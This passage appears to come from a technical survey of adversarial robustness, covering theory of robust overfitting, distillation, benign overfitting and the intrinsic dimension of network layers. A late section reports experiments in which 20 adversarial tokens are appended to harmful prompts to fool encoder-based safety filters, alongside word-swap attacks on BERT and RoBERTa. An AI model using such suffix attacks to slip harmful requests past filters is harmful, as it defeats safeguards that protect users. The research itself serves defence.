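For functions whose loss under attack stays below a set limit, More and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that also depends on ρ. As n grows, this bound levels off at (σ − √e)/ρ, which is 2 in the example. They conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale. But a function's loss on unperturbed inputs is never higher than its loss under attack, so their theorem also covers the same functions with ρ = 0. Setting ρ = 0 gives a larger bound, which keeps growing as n^(1/d). The dependence on ρ therefore comes from the proof and doesn't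 show that robust functions behave differently.

The local bound is also uninformative at realistic sample sizes. In the example, with d = 27 and a hidden constant of 1, it is positive only when n exceeds 10²⁹.

### Network size on a manifold

Bubeck and Sellke count the weights needed to fit n given points. A network may need far more weights to be robust on the whole distribution. In the 2022 paper *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues proved that the required size can grow exponentially with d, even for well-separated classes. If the data lie on a manifold of intrinsic dimension k, a size exponential in k is enough, but they proved that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

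A covering argument explains the exponential. Dividing each of k directions in half gives 2 to the power k patches. If neighbouring patches can have unrelated labels, a network has to store a separate answer for each patch. There are 134 million patches when k = 27, and when k = 3,072 the number of patches has 925 digits.

With a base of 2, the earlier estimates of intrinsic dimension for CIFAR-10, from 9 to about 32, give from 512 to more than 4 billion patches. A smaller perturbation radius would need finer patches and so a larger base. The lower bound also relies on labels that vary irregularly from patch to patch, and photographs of cats and dogs are presumably much more orderly. The theorem therefore shows that low intrinsic dimension makes robust networks of moderate size possible, but not how large a network CIFAR-10 needs.

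### When accuracy and robustness stop competing

Dimension also affects whether robustness costs accuracy. For two normal classes with opposite means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the classifier that best withstands ℓ₂ attacks of radius ρ is known exactly. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, restates the formula from earlier work. The weights are

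w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is the number that makes τ‖w‖₂ equal to ρ. With no attack, τ is zero and w is the most accurate classifier. A larger τ reduces the influence of coordinates that are reliable only because their variance is small.

Take the two coordinates from the earlier linear example, with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. At a radius of 0.2, direct calculation gives:

| Classifier | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
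|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 10 | 7.9% | 50.3% |
| Most robust | 0.82 and 0.45 | 14.6% | 20.5% |

No amount of data removes this conflict, because both classifiers already use the true means and variances.

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, show that low-dimensional structure in the data can reduce the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. They study Gaussian mixtures and generalised linear models whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and prove that some classifiers are then nearly optimal for both. In one experiment, they train a mixture of factor analysers on MNIST images, describing each image by a few hidden factors plus noise.

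To see how this can happen, suppose that each of the two numbers in the example appears in 100 pixels. The input then has 200 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 2. A classifier can average the copies, as with the redundant measurements earlier, so an ℓ₂ attack of length 0.2 now shifts the averages by at most 0.02. The most accurate classifier still has a standard error of 7.9%, but its robust error falls from 50.3% to 10.2%. That is only 0.2 percentage points above the robust error of the most robust classifier, so the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness almost disappears.

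The improvement depends on how the attacker's budget scales. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every pixel by 0.2 still shifts both averages by 0.2 however many copies there are, so the copies give no protection.

This is compatible with the argument by Haldar and colleagues that a large dimension gap makes networks fragile. Extra coordinates make better classifiers possible, because a classifier can use them to average out the attack, but they also give standard training more directions in which it can put harmful weights without raising the loss on the data.

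### Linear transformers that learn a robust rule from examples

The formula for w requires each task's mean and covariance. Kumano asks whether a single network can work out the robust rule for a new task from ordinary labelled examples. The network is a transformer, the type used in current language models, which can learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. It combines the examples using linear attention, a simplification that makes the mathematics tractable.

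The network trains on T tasks. Each is the same pair of normal classes, rotated at random in d dimensions. For each task, the network receives N unperturbed, labeled examples, followed by one new input to classify. Adversarial training perturbs only this new input.

Each layer can multiply by the covariance Σ of the examples once more, so L layers in Kumano's construction produce a linear classifier whose weights are a combination of μ, Σμ, and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. r layers are enough to guarantee the robust classifier, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. In the two-coordinate example, r = 2 regardless of the number of pixels.

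With at least r layers, adversarial training brings the robust error within about 1/√T + 1/N of the best possible for any classifier, including on rotations the network has never seen. (The theorem assumes that training finds the best weights, and a separate result shows that gradient flow does so in a restricted two-layer case.) Standard training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless r = 1, in which case all the relevant variances are equal and the most accurate classifier is already the most robust.

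In simulations with d = 100 and r = 10, a ten-layer network with adversarial training essentially reached the best possible robust error, while one with standard training stayed far from it. Two layers were nearly enough. The proof needs r layers to match the optimum exactly, but the two-coordinate example suggests that a rough correction for the variances may do almost as well. In that example, a single layer can give weights proportional to the means, 1 and 0.1, and these have a robust error of 20.9%, compared with the optimum of 20.5%.

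Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to tell apart pairs of image classes that were absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

The number of examples needed in the input follows the same pattern as in Schmidt and colleagues' result. Under mild conditions, the network needs one example for standard prediction and a number proportional to √d for robust prediction to come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error. Adversarial training across many earlier tasks doesn't remove this requirement, because each new task has its own rotation and the network must estimate the means again. Here too, d is the number of directions in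 which the data vary, since the covariance has no zero variances.

### The exact course of adversarial training

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) calculates the whole course of training, whereas the results above concern the best classifier or the end of training. It considers models that depend on a single weighted sum w·x, with inputs drawn from one or two normal distributions and stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. As d grows, the random learning curve approaches the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. The difference shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for d = 3,072, ignoring constants.

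The clearest case is least squares, with the target y = u·x and one normal distribution centred at zero. Let γ be the learning rate, ε the ℓ₂ radius, and q the length of the weight vector divided by the typical prediction error. On average, adversarial training then acts like standard training with two changes:

learning rate: γ(1 + 0.8εq)

ridge penalty: (ε² + 0.8ε/q) / (1 + 0.8εq)

The ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero and is strong when they are small relative to the error. As the error falls, q rises, so the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate grows. No constant learning rate therefore brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Even the best weights have a positive loss under attack, so updates on single examples keep moving them. In standard least squares without noise, a small enough constant rate does bring the weights steadily closer.

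If the weights converge, each one ends at λ/(λ + r̃) times its target value, where λ is the variance in that weight's direction and r̃ is the final ridge penalty. With a very small learning rate and all variances equal to 1, the weights reach their full target values for ε up to about 0.8 and go to zero above about 1.25, the same limits as for the single-index predictor earlier.

Unequal variances lower the first limit sharply. Suppose the target gives equal weight to two directions with variances 1 and 0.01. Sabelli's formulas then give limits of 0.11 and 1.25. At ε = 0.44, training keeps about 95% of the weight in the first direction and only 17% in the second. The second weight was as large as the first but contributed little to the prediction, so shrinking it loses little accuracy and reduces how much an attacker can change the prediction. The limits depend on the variances and the target,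 so adding coordinates with no variance and no target weight doesn't change them.

Those extra coordinates do affect how long training takes. Standard training never changes a weight in a direction where the data have no variance. In Sabelli's equations, adversarial training shrinks that weight at a rate of at least γε²/d per step. In classification this shrinking can stall once the network's predictions are confident, but with squared loss it continues. With γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, removing 99% of the weight takes at most about 1.4 million steps, which use as many examples as 28 passes over CIFAR-10.

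## Why robustness on training data may fail on test data

A large network can learn to classify almost every attacked training image correctly and still get about half of attacked test images wrong. Longer training often makes the test result worse. Researchers disagree about what the network learns late in training. In some cases, a perfect fit to the training data provably does no harm.

### Robustness that peaks and then falls

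Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this decline robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test error dropped to 43.2% soon after they first cut the learning rate, at the 100th pass over the data. It then rose to 51.4%, while robust training error kept falling. The same thing happened on other image sets under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
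|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Standard training rarely does this. Its test error usually keeps improving, or levels off, after the network has fitted all the training data.

Early stopping avoids most of the damage from overfitting. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. For a ResNet18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the lowest of the run. Weight penalties and image augmentation, each used alone, did no better than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

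### Memorising each image with its surroundings

A network can fit attacked training images without becoming robust on new ones. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, who also built the patch model, give a simple construction. Start with a standard classifier g that is accurate on unperturbed images but easy to fool. Then add an exception around each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ:

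- if x is within ε of some xᵢ, output yᵢ
- otherwise, output g(x)

No attack of size ε on a training image can change the output. A new image usually lies outside the ε-neighbourhoods of all the training images, so the combined network gives it the same label as g does. That label is correct when the image is unperturbed but often wrong when it is attacked. Li and Li call this robust memorisation. It requires the classes to be more than 2ε apart, so that neighbourhoods with different labels don't overlap.

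Checking whether an input is close to one training image takes about D weights, where D is the number of coordinates. N training images need about N × D extra weights, ignoring logarithms, or 153.6 million for CIFAR-10. This is far smaller than the exponential size that robustness on new images can require, and Li and Li suggest that this is why adversarial training ends in memorisation.

Real networks can memorise with fewer weights than this. In Li and Li's CIFAR-10 runs, a wide ResNet with about 46 million weights reached 99.57% robust training accuracy. A version one tenth as wide reached only 64.19%.

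### Why training ends in memorisation

The construction shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. Li and Li therefore analysed a two-layer network trained on images made of patches. One patch contains the signal αy·w\*, where y is the label, w\* is a unit vector and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise perpendicular to w\*. The training attack can weaken the signal but cannot change the noise. The loss is computed on both unperturbed and attacked images.

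In the simplest case, each filter cubes its response to a patch. If an attack removes 90% of the signal, the signal's contribution to the output falls to a thousandth of its former size. Training then has three phases:

1. The filters align with w\* until the network classifies unperturbed images correctly.
2. This growth almost stops. Unperturbed images now have little loss, and attacked images contain too little signal to drive further growth.
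3. The filters align with the noise in each training image. The attack leaves this noise unchanged, so it identifies the image and lowers the remaining loss.

Li and Li prove that standard test error and robust training error both end close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. New images contain different noise, so the noise the network memorised in training doesn't help once an attack removes most of the signal.

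In this model, the network memorises the training data because that is faster than learning a robust solution, not because a robust solution needs too many weights. A single filter along w\* with a large enough weight would withstand every attack used in training, since these attacks never remove the signal completely. The theorem describes only the end of training, so it explains a gap between training and test robustness but doesn't show that test robustness was ever higher.

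Their simulation is less informative because the attack radius equalled the signal strength. An attacker could therefore remove the signal entirely, so no classifier could have had a robust test accuracy above 50%. The network reached 17.5%, compared with 100% robust accuracy on the training data and 98.5% standard accuracy on the test data.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Li and Li's network memorises every training image. Evidence from adversarial distillation, however, suggests that a minority of images causes most of the gap between training and test robustness. In this method, a student network trains on attacked images to match the class probabilities of a teacher network that is already robust.

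More robust teachers don't reliably produce more robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares public robust networks as teachers for a ResNet-18, using six distillation methods. A common form of adversarial training without a teacher gives 46.46% robust accuracy. Some teachers raised the student's average robust accuracy more than 3 percentage points above this baseline, while others left it more than 3 points below.

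Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the difference to images they call robustly unlearnable. For each network design, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a much larger wide ResNet.

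At least 3,658 of the images that every ResNet-18 failed on were classified correctly by at least one of the large networks, so bad labels can't be the main reason for the failures. Lee and Chung conclude that classifying these images depends on robust features that small networks cannot represent.

### Confident and uncertain teachers

Their theory uses a similar patch model with two robust features, u and v. Most training images contain u, and a few contain v instead. The student's weights must stay perpendicular to v, so the student can't detect v. Both teachers are confident on images with u. On images with v, the "bad" teacher is also confident, while the "good" one assigns each class a probability of 0.5. The bad teacher is at least as good a classifier as the good one, since it detects a robust feature that the good one misses.

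For each image, the force that training exerts on the student's output is

teacher's probability for the label − student's probability for the label

The student soon learns u, so the difference between its probability and the teacher's becomes small for images that contain u. On an image with v, the student's probability stays near 0.5. If a bad teacher gives 0.999, the difference is 0.499, and the student can reduce it only by responding to the random noise in that image. If the teacher gives 0.5, the difference is zero, and training doesn't push the student to memorise the noise. Ordinary adversarial training acts like the bad teacher because its labels have probability 1.

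Lee and Chung prove that if every training image contains u, ordinary adversarial training leaves the responses to noise at their small starting size, and robust test error tends to zero. They also prove that if between a constant number and about log d images contain v, where d is the number of coordinates in a patch, the student memorises the noise of at least one of them. Its robust test error is then at least about one half, even though it has learned u and every test image contains u. Distillation from the bad teacher has the same result, but with the good teacher the error still tends to zero.

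An attacker can use memorised noise to cause errors on other images. Each noise coordinate is typically smaller than the attack radius, so the attacker can add roughly the memorised pattern, with its sign reversed, to any test image. The student's response to this pattern outweighs the signal from u.

The proof also gives the timing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, memorisation takes longer than learning u by a factor of

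N × (signal length / noise length)³

where N is the number of training images. With 1,000 images and noise twice as long as the signal, the factor is 125. The N appears because each image's noise affects only its own share of the gradient, while nearly all the images contribute to learning u.

The theorem relies on training attacks being unable to change the noise patches, a restriction that Lee and Chung adopted from Li and Li. They call this setting idealised and argue that if training fails even under these conditions, the teacher must be the cause. But the restriction also makes memorisation easier. An attacker with the full radius could erase most of the noise from a training image, so memorising that noise would reduce the loss much less.

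The experiments on photographs don't have this restriction. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18. As that share grew, robust test accuracy fell under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but stayed stable with an uncertain teacher.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on unlearnable images, which for ten classes runs from 0 for complete confidence to 2.30 for equal probabilities:

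| Teacher's entropy | Average fall from peak robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 7.23 points | 40.68% | 84.33% |
| 1.882 | 0.53 points | 50.59% | 85.10% |

Across a wider set of teachers, the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with the student's final robustness, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with it. But a teacher that is uncertain about hard images may give softer labels in general, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of soft labels on the unlearnable images from the effect of softer labels overall. Softening only the labels of the unlearnable images would separate them.

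### When overfitting does no harm

Overfitting is benign when a network fits noisy training data almost perfectly and still predicts new data about as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that standard training has a sharp signal-to-noise threshold. Test loss can be arbitrarily small above this threshold, and overfitting is harmful below it.

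Similar results exist for adversarial training. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that linear classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data can have nearly optimal standard and robust error under moderate attacks. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that this proof does not show that the classifier fits the attacked training data. They prove both the fit and the nearly optimal error for two-layer networks on two noisy clusters with centres μ and −μ.

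In one of their simulations, the networks fitted 100 attacked examples perfectly, although about 10% of the labels were wrong. Robust test error still settled near 10%, the lowest possible with that many wrong labels. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates, μ had length 5 and the attack radius was 0.5. If the weights were the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, a typical input would lie at a distance of about 4 from the decision boundary, give or take 1, which is much larger than the attack radius. Wang and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict robust overfitting on photographs, because it covers one kind of data and limited attacks.

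Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend the theory to a simplified vision transformer, a network that uses attention to weight the patches of an image. One of the M patches contains a signal of length ‖μ‖, and the others contain noise with standard deviation σ in d coordinates. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

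Ignoring constants, the theorem has two cases for N training images and an ℓ₂ attack of radius τ on each patch:

| Attack radius τ | Required N × SNR² | Behaviour of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ‖μ‖/log d_h | At least 1 | Learns to favour the signal patch |
| Between ‖μ‖/log d_h and a fraction of ‖μ‖ | At least 1/(target training loss) | Stays almost uniform, so the network is effectively linear |

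Here d_h is the width of the attention layer. If the signal is a tenth as long as the noise, the first case needs about 100 images. With a target loss of 0.01, the second needs about 10,000, and training takes M times as long. In both cases robust training loss reaches the target, and robust test error is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖. The real limit is lower. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular, so an attacker with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint and make the classes indistinguishable.

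In simulations with 2 to 22 training images and a radius of 0.05‖μ‖, the boundary between success and failure followed N × SNR², as predicted. These simulations used 1,024 coordinates per patch, far fewer than the theorem requires. For 100 images, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the theorem requires about 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These results are compatible with the harmful cases. In the transformer model, every image contains a signal that the network can represent, and the attack leaves much of it intact. In Lee and Chung's harmful regime, some images have no such signal, and in Li and Li's model, the attack removes almost all of it.

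Overfitting can also be harmless for standard error but harmful for robustness. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear regression without adversarial training. They proved that the smallest weights that fit noisy labels exactly can have a standard error that tends to zero while their error under attack grows without limit.

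Suppose there are 1,000 examples with label noise of variance 1, and the inputs have a million minor directions, each with variance one millionth. Fitting the noise through these directions adds only about 0.001 to the squared error on new inputs. But the weights that fit the noise have a squared length of about 1,000, so an ℓ₂ attack of length 0.1 adds about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the squared error. Hao and Zhang note that without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones and stay robust. Low-variance directions, which help make standard-trained networks fragile, therefore also let a model fit label noise.

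### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that overfitting networks don't merely add noise but lose useful cross-class features, which are features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in adversarial training, both shared and class-specific features reduce the loss. Later, Wei and colleagues argue, the network can reduce the loss further only by dropping the shared ones, because the labels give "truck" a probability of zero for every car.

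To measure this, they multiplied each feature in the last hidden layer by its weight for a class, and averaged the results over attacked test images of that class. They then compared these lists between classes using cosine similarity, and added up the positive values. For ten classes the total can range from 0 to 90. In a run of 200 passes over CIFAR-10, it changed together with robust test accuracy:

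| Stage | Similarity between classes | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10th pass | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best, 108th pass | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last, 200th pass | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The similarity also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under ℓ₂ attacks, and in a vision transformer. It barely changed with a training radius of 2/255, a setting with little overfitting, or with soft labels from a teacher model.

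A small linear model shows how the loss can favour dropping shared features. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature present has mean m and standard deviation s. With weight w₁ on the class-specific features and w₂ on the shared ones, the average worst-case margin under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε is

w₁(m − 2ε) + w₂(m − s/√π − 2ε)

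The extra s/√π appears because the margin is measured against only the stronger of the two rival classes. With m = s = 1, training sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds about 0.22. But at ε = 0.3, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases robust accuracy against any one rival class from 66% to 71%. Wei and colleagues prove that softened labels raise the radius at which w₂ becomes zero.

This model does not include a finite training set or training time. It explains how a lower robust loss can come with lower robust accuracy, but not why accuracy rises on training images while it falls on test images. The measurements on real networks are correlations, so the loss of shared features could be a result of memorisation rather than its cause.

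### When to stop and which labels to soften

Lee and Chung's theory implies that training should stop after the network has learned the signal and before it memorises noise. With a suitably uncertain teacher, training can safely continue well past the point where memorisation would otherwise begin. In Wei and colleagues' account, the best time to stop is when the similarity between classes peaks. In the benign cases, early stopping is unnecessary. Li and Li's theorem doesn't give a stopping time, because it doesn't show that robust test accuracy is higher before memorisation.

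*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) suggests that training should stop earlier when attacks are stronger. For convex losses, its bound on the gap between training and test performance grows with both the attack radius and the number of steps. But the bound is only an upper limit, and deep networks don't have convex losses. In Wei and colleagues' runs, the fall from the peak was smaller at the larger radius, at 3.2 percentage points for 16/255 compared with 5.3 for 8/255. They explain that a network trained with a large radius learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

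The accounts differ more sharply over labels. Under Lee and Chung's theory, only the images that a particular student can't learn robustly would need soft labels, about 10% of CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and 3% for the large wide ResNet. Wei and colleagues' hypothesis supports softening every label, ideally towards classes that share features, so that the label for a car gives some probability to truck. In the benign cases, even wrong labels can do little harm.

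Lee and Chung's explanation fits the results on the CIFAR-10 subsets somewhat better. The runs without a teacher used hard labels for every subset, yet overfitting became worse as the share of unlearnable images grew. A more direct test would soften the labels of only the unlearnable images in one run and only the learnable ones in another. If lost cross-class features are the main cause, the second run should overfit less.

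## Intrinsic dimension measured in deep networks

If surplus dimensions make networks fragile, adversarial perturbations should lead away from the data. Checking this on real images requires estimating where the data manifold lies. Some researchers also claim that training on off-manifold examples makes networks more robust and that training on on-manifold examples makes them more accurate.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

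Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a generator for each class that turns ten numbers into an image.

They then attacked convolutional networks in two ways. The first was ordinary PGD on the pixels, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The second changed the generator's input, so the result was always an image the generator could produce.

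The pixel attacks moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle. When Stutz and colleagues searched for the manifold image closest to an attacked letter, they nearly always found the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the directions towards its 50 nearest neighbours.

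On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find, but they exist. They change the image visibly, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary test errors, since each one is a plausible new image that the network misclassifies. Training on such examples improved standard accuracy. More training data also made a network more accurate without making it less robust, so Stutz and colleagues reject the idea that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They add that the attacker in the model of Tsipras and colleagues can change an input's true label, which makes that conflict partly a matter of definition.

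The right angle rules out attacks that run mainly along the manifold, but it doesn't show that networks are unusually sensitive in the other directions. The manifold accounts for only 50 of the 784 directions in an image of a handwritten character, so a random perturbation would also have about 97% of its length outside those 50.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that on-manifold examples also limit any purely off-manifold explanation. But except for the letters, "on-manifold" here means only that the generator can produce the image, and some of its images aren't quite natural.

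### A boundary that clings to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric picture of how networks become fragile. In a simplified example, all natural images lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with cats and dogs scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a nearly horizontal decision boundary that almost coincides with the sheet, rather than the vertical wall one might expect between the two groups. The boundary dips just below each group of cats and rises just above each group of dogs.

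In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the sheet of images, usually quickly, and then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. That steepness also makes the network fragile, since an attacker only has to move an image a short way off the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction from cats to dogs.

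In this picture, adversarial training deepens the dimples. If the boundary is ε from an image and the attack goes ε past it, the boundary has to move about 2ε further away. It then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which could explain the loss of standard accuracy. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the sheet, so attacks on robust networks start to resemble the target class.

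Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two-layer networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. Each example has only one dimension beyond those of the data, so the boundary can follow the data in only one way. With thousands of extra dimensions, a boundary can contain the whole manifold and still tilt in thousands of directions. In that case, the picture explains why each network has adversarial examples close to the data, but not why an attack on one network works on another.

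Shamir and colleagues also apply the picture to the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on perturbed images with the wrong labels. Suppose the original images lie at height 0. The attack moves cats down to −2ε, where they are labeled "dog", and dogs up to 2ε, where they are labeled "cat". In Shamir and colleagues' account, the second network's boundary first clings to these displaced images and then bends back by ε. It ends up at height −ε under the original cats and ε over the original dogs, just like the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies ordinary images correctly.

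This argument omits a simpler boundary, a flat one at height 0. It also separates the relabelled images, and it is 2ε from each of them instead of ε. The original images would lie exactly on it, so the network could only guess their labels. The explanation therefore works only if training produces a wavy boundary rather than a flat one with a larger margin.

Another difficulty is that removing surplus dimensions with PCA didn't make networks robust in experiments that Haldar's group cited. The result isn't decisive, because PCA removes only directions in which the data vary little across the whole dataset, and a curved manifold still has surplus dimensions inside the space that PCA keeps.

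### Dimension from layer to layer

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, so its outputs have an intrinsic dimension too. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses this dimension to explain why adversarial training affects some kinds of network differently from others. Image networks become much more robust but lose accuracy. Encoder language models such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for tasks like classification, become only somewhat more robust but lose little or no accuracy.

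The 2024 version of their work describes the measurements. For each layer, Altinisik and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the layer's output for each input.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of these outputs with the two-nearest-neighbour method, and divide it by the number of coordinates in the layer.
3. Find the smallest set of principal directions that reconstructs the outputs to within a chosen error.
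4. Attack some test inputs and measure how much of each layer output lies outside those directions. A larger remainder counts as further off the manifold.

In two encoder models (BERT and RoBERTa), the normalised dimension fell from the first layer to the last, and attacked inputs moved further off the manifold. In three image networks (ViT, DeiT and VGG-13) and three text-generating decoder models (LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna and Mistral-7b), the dimension rose with depth, and attacked inputs were furthest off the manifold in the early layers.

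Their explanation combines these trends with the claim about on-manifold and off-manifold examples. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input. In an image network, the perturbed layer has low dimension, so the perturbation mostly leaves the manifold, which improves robustness but reduces accuracy. In an encoder, the perturbed layer has high dimension, so the perturbation mostly stays on the manifold, which preserves accuracy but improves robustness less.

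### Perturbing the layer with the lowest dimension

SMAAT is an adversarial training method that finds the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension and perturbs that layer's activations instead of the input. In image networks and decoders, this is the first layer, so SMAAT is the same as ordinary adversarial training. In encoders, it is the last layer, and SMAAT freezes everything before the final classifier and trains only the classifier, using five-step PGD on the activations it receives.

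Altinisik and colleagues tested the trained models with three attacks that replace words with similar ones. The table compares SMAAT with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. The first figure is robust accuracy, averaged over the three attacks, and the figure in brackets is standard accuracy:

| Model and dataset | Standard training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 34.2% (94.5%) | 47.1% (95.1%) | 73.5% (94.6%) |
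| BERT, film reviews | 8.7% (92.2%) | 32.6% (93.2%) | 67.4% (92.2%) |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 8.0% (97.0%) | 10.6% (95.6%) | 75.9% (97.0%) |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 30.5% (94.7%) | 55.8% (95.6%) | 76.9% (94.6%) |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 3.8% (94.0%) | 18.1% (94.3%) | 72.9% (93.5%) |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 15.7% (97.9%) | 39.9% (97.0%) | 82.6% (98.0%) |

They also tested encoders as filters for harmful prompts. An attacker added 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to each harmful prompt, chosen to fool the filter. On one set of prompts, filters with standard training or FreeLB++ caught none of the attacked prompts, while SMAAT filters caught 97.5% to 100%. On a second set, SMAAT raised the share caught from FreeLB++'s 34.0% to 96.8% for RoBERTa, but only from 48.5% to 51.6% for BERT.

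The published abstract probably misstates how much computation SMAAT saves. It gives a 25–33% cut in GPU time. According to the 2024 version, SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, a saving of roughly 67–75%, which is consistent with that version's report that it trains about three times as fast. The larger saving is also more plausible because the attack passes through only the last layer and adds little computation to each step.

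The gains in robustness are surprisingly large for a method that retrains only the final classifier. When Hua and colleagues did this with standard-trained image networks, robust accuracy stayed below 5%. Part of the gain may also come from the word attacks, which choose replacements based on changes in the model's probabilities. If those probabilities stay very close to 0 or 1, the search can fail even if the classifier isn't robust. An attack that uses only the predicted labels would help rule this out.

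The evidence that on-manifold examples improve accuracy is weak. FreeLB++ had higher standard accuracy than standard training in four of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, and lower accuracy in the other two, by 0.9 and 1.4. Each test used 1,000 texts, so each accuracy figure alone has a sampling error of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

### What the layer trends can show

The eight models come from three families that differ in much more than dimension. The image networks were attacked with PGD on pixels, the encoders with word replacements, and the decoders with added strings of tokens. Any of these differences could explain a trend that separates the families.

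For the decoders, Altinisik and colleagues estimated the manifold from a dataset of ordinary helpful conversations but attacked prompts from a collection of harmful requests. Some of the measured distance from the manifold may therefore reflect the change of subject rather than the attack.

The link between low dimension and off-manifold attacks also comes partly from geometry. If the data occupy k of a layer's n directions, a random perturbation has, on average, a fraction 1 − k/n of its squared length outside them, so the fraction is larger when k is smaller. The same pattern holds for any perturbation that isn't strongly concentrated in the data's directions, whether or not it fools the network.

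Earlier work found that intrinsic dimension in image networks first rises with depth and then falls. Altinisik and colleagues divide the dimension by the number of coordinates, and this normalised dimension keeps rising. They explain that this happens because the later layers of convolutional networks have fewer coordinates. In the transformers, they measured only one token's vector. They note that this vector starts with a specific value and takes several layers to gather information from the input, so a low dimension in the first layers may have little to do with the images or texts.

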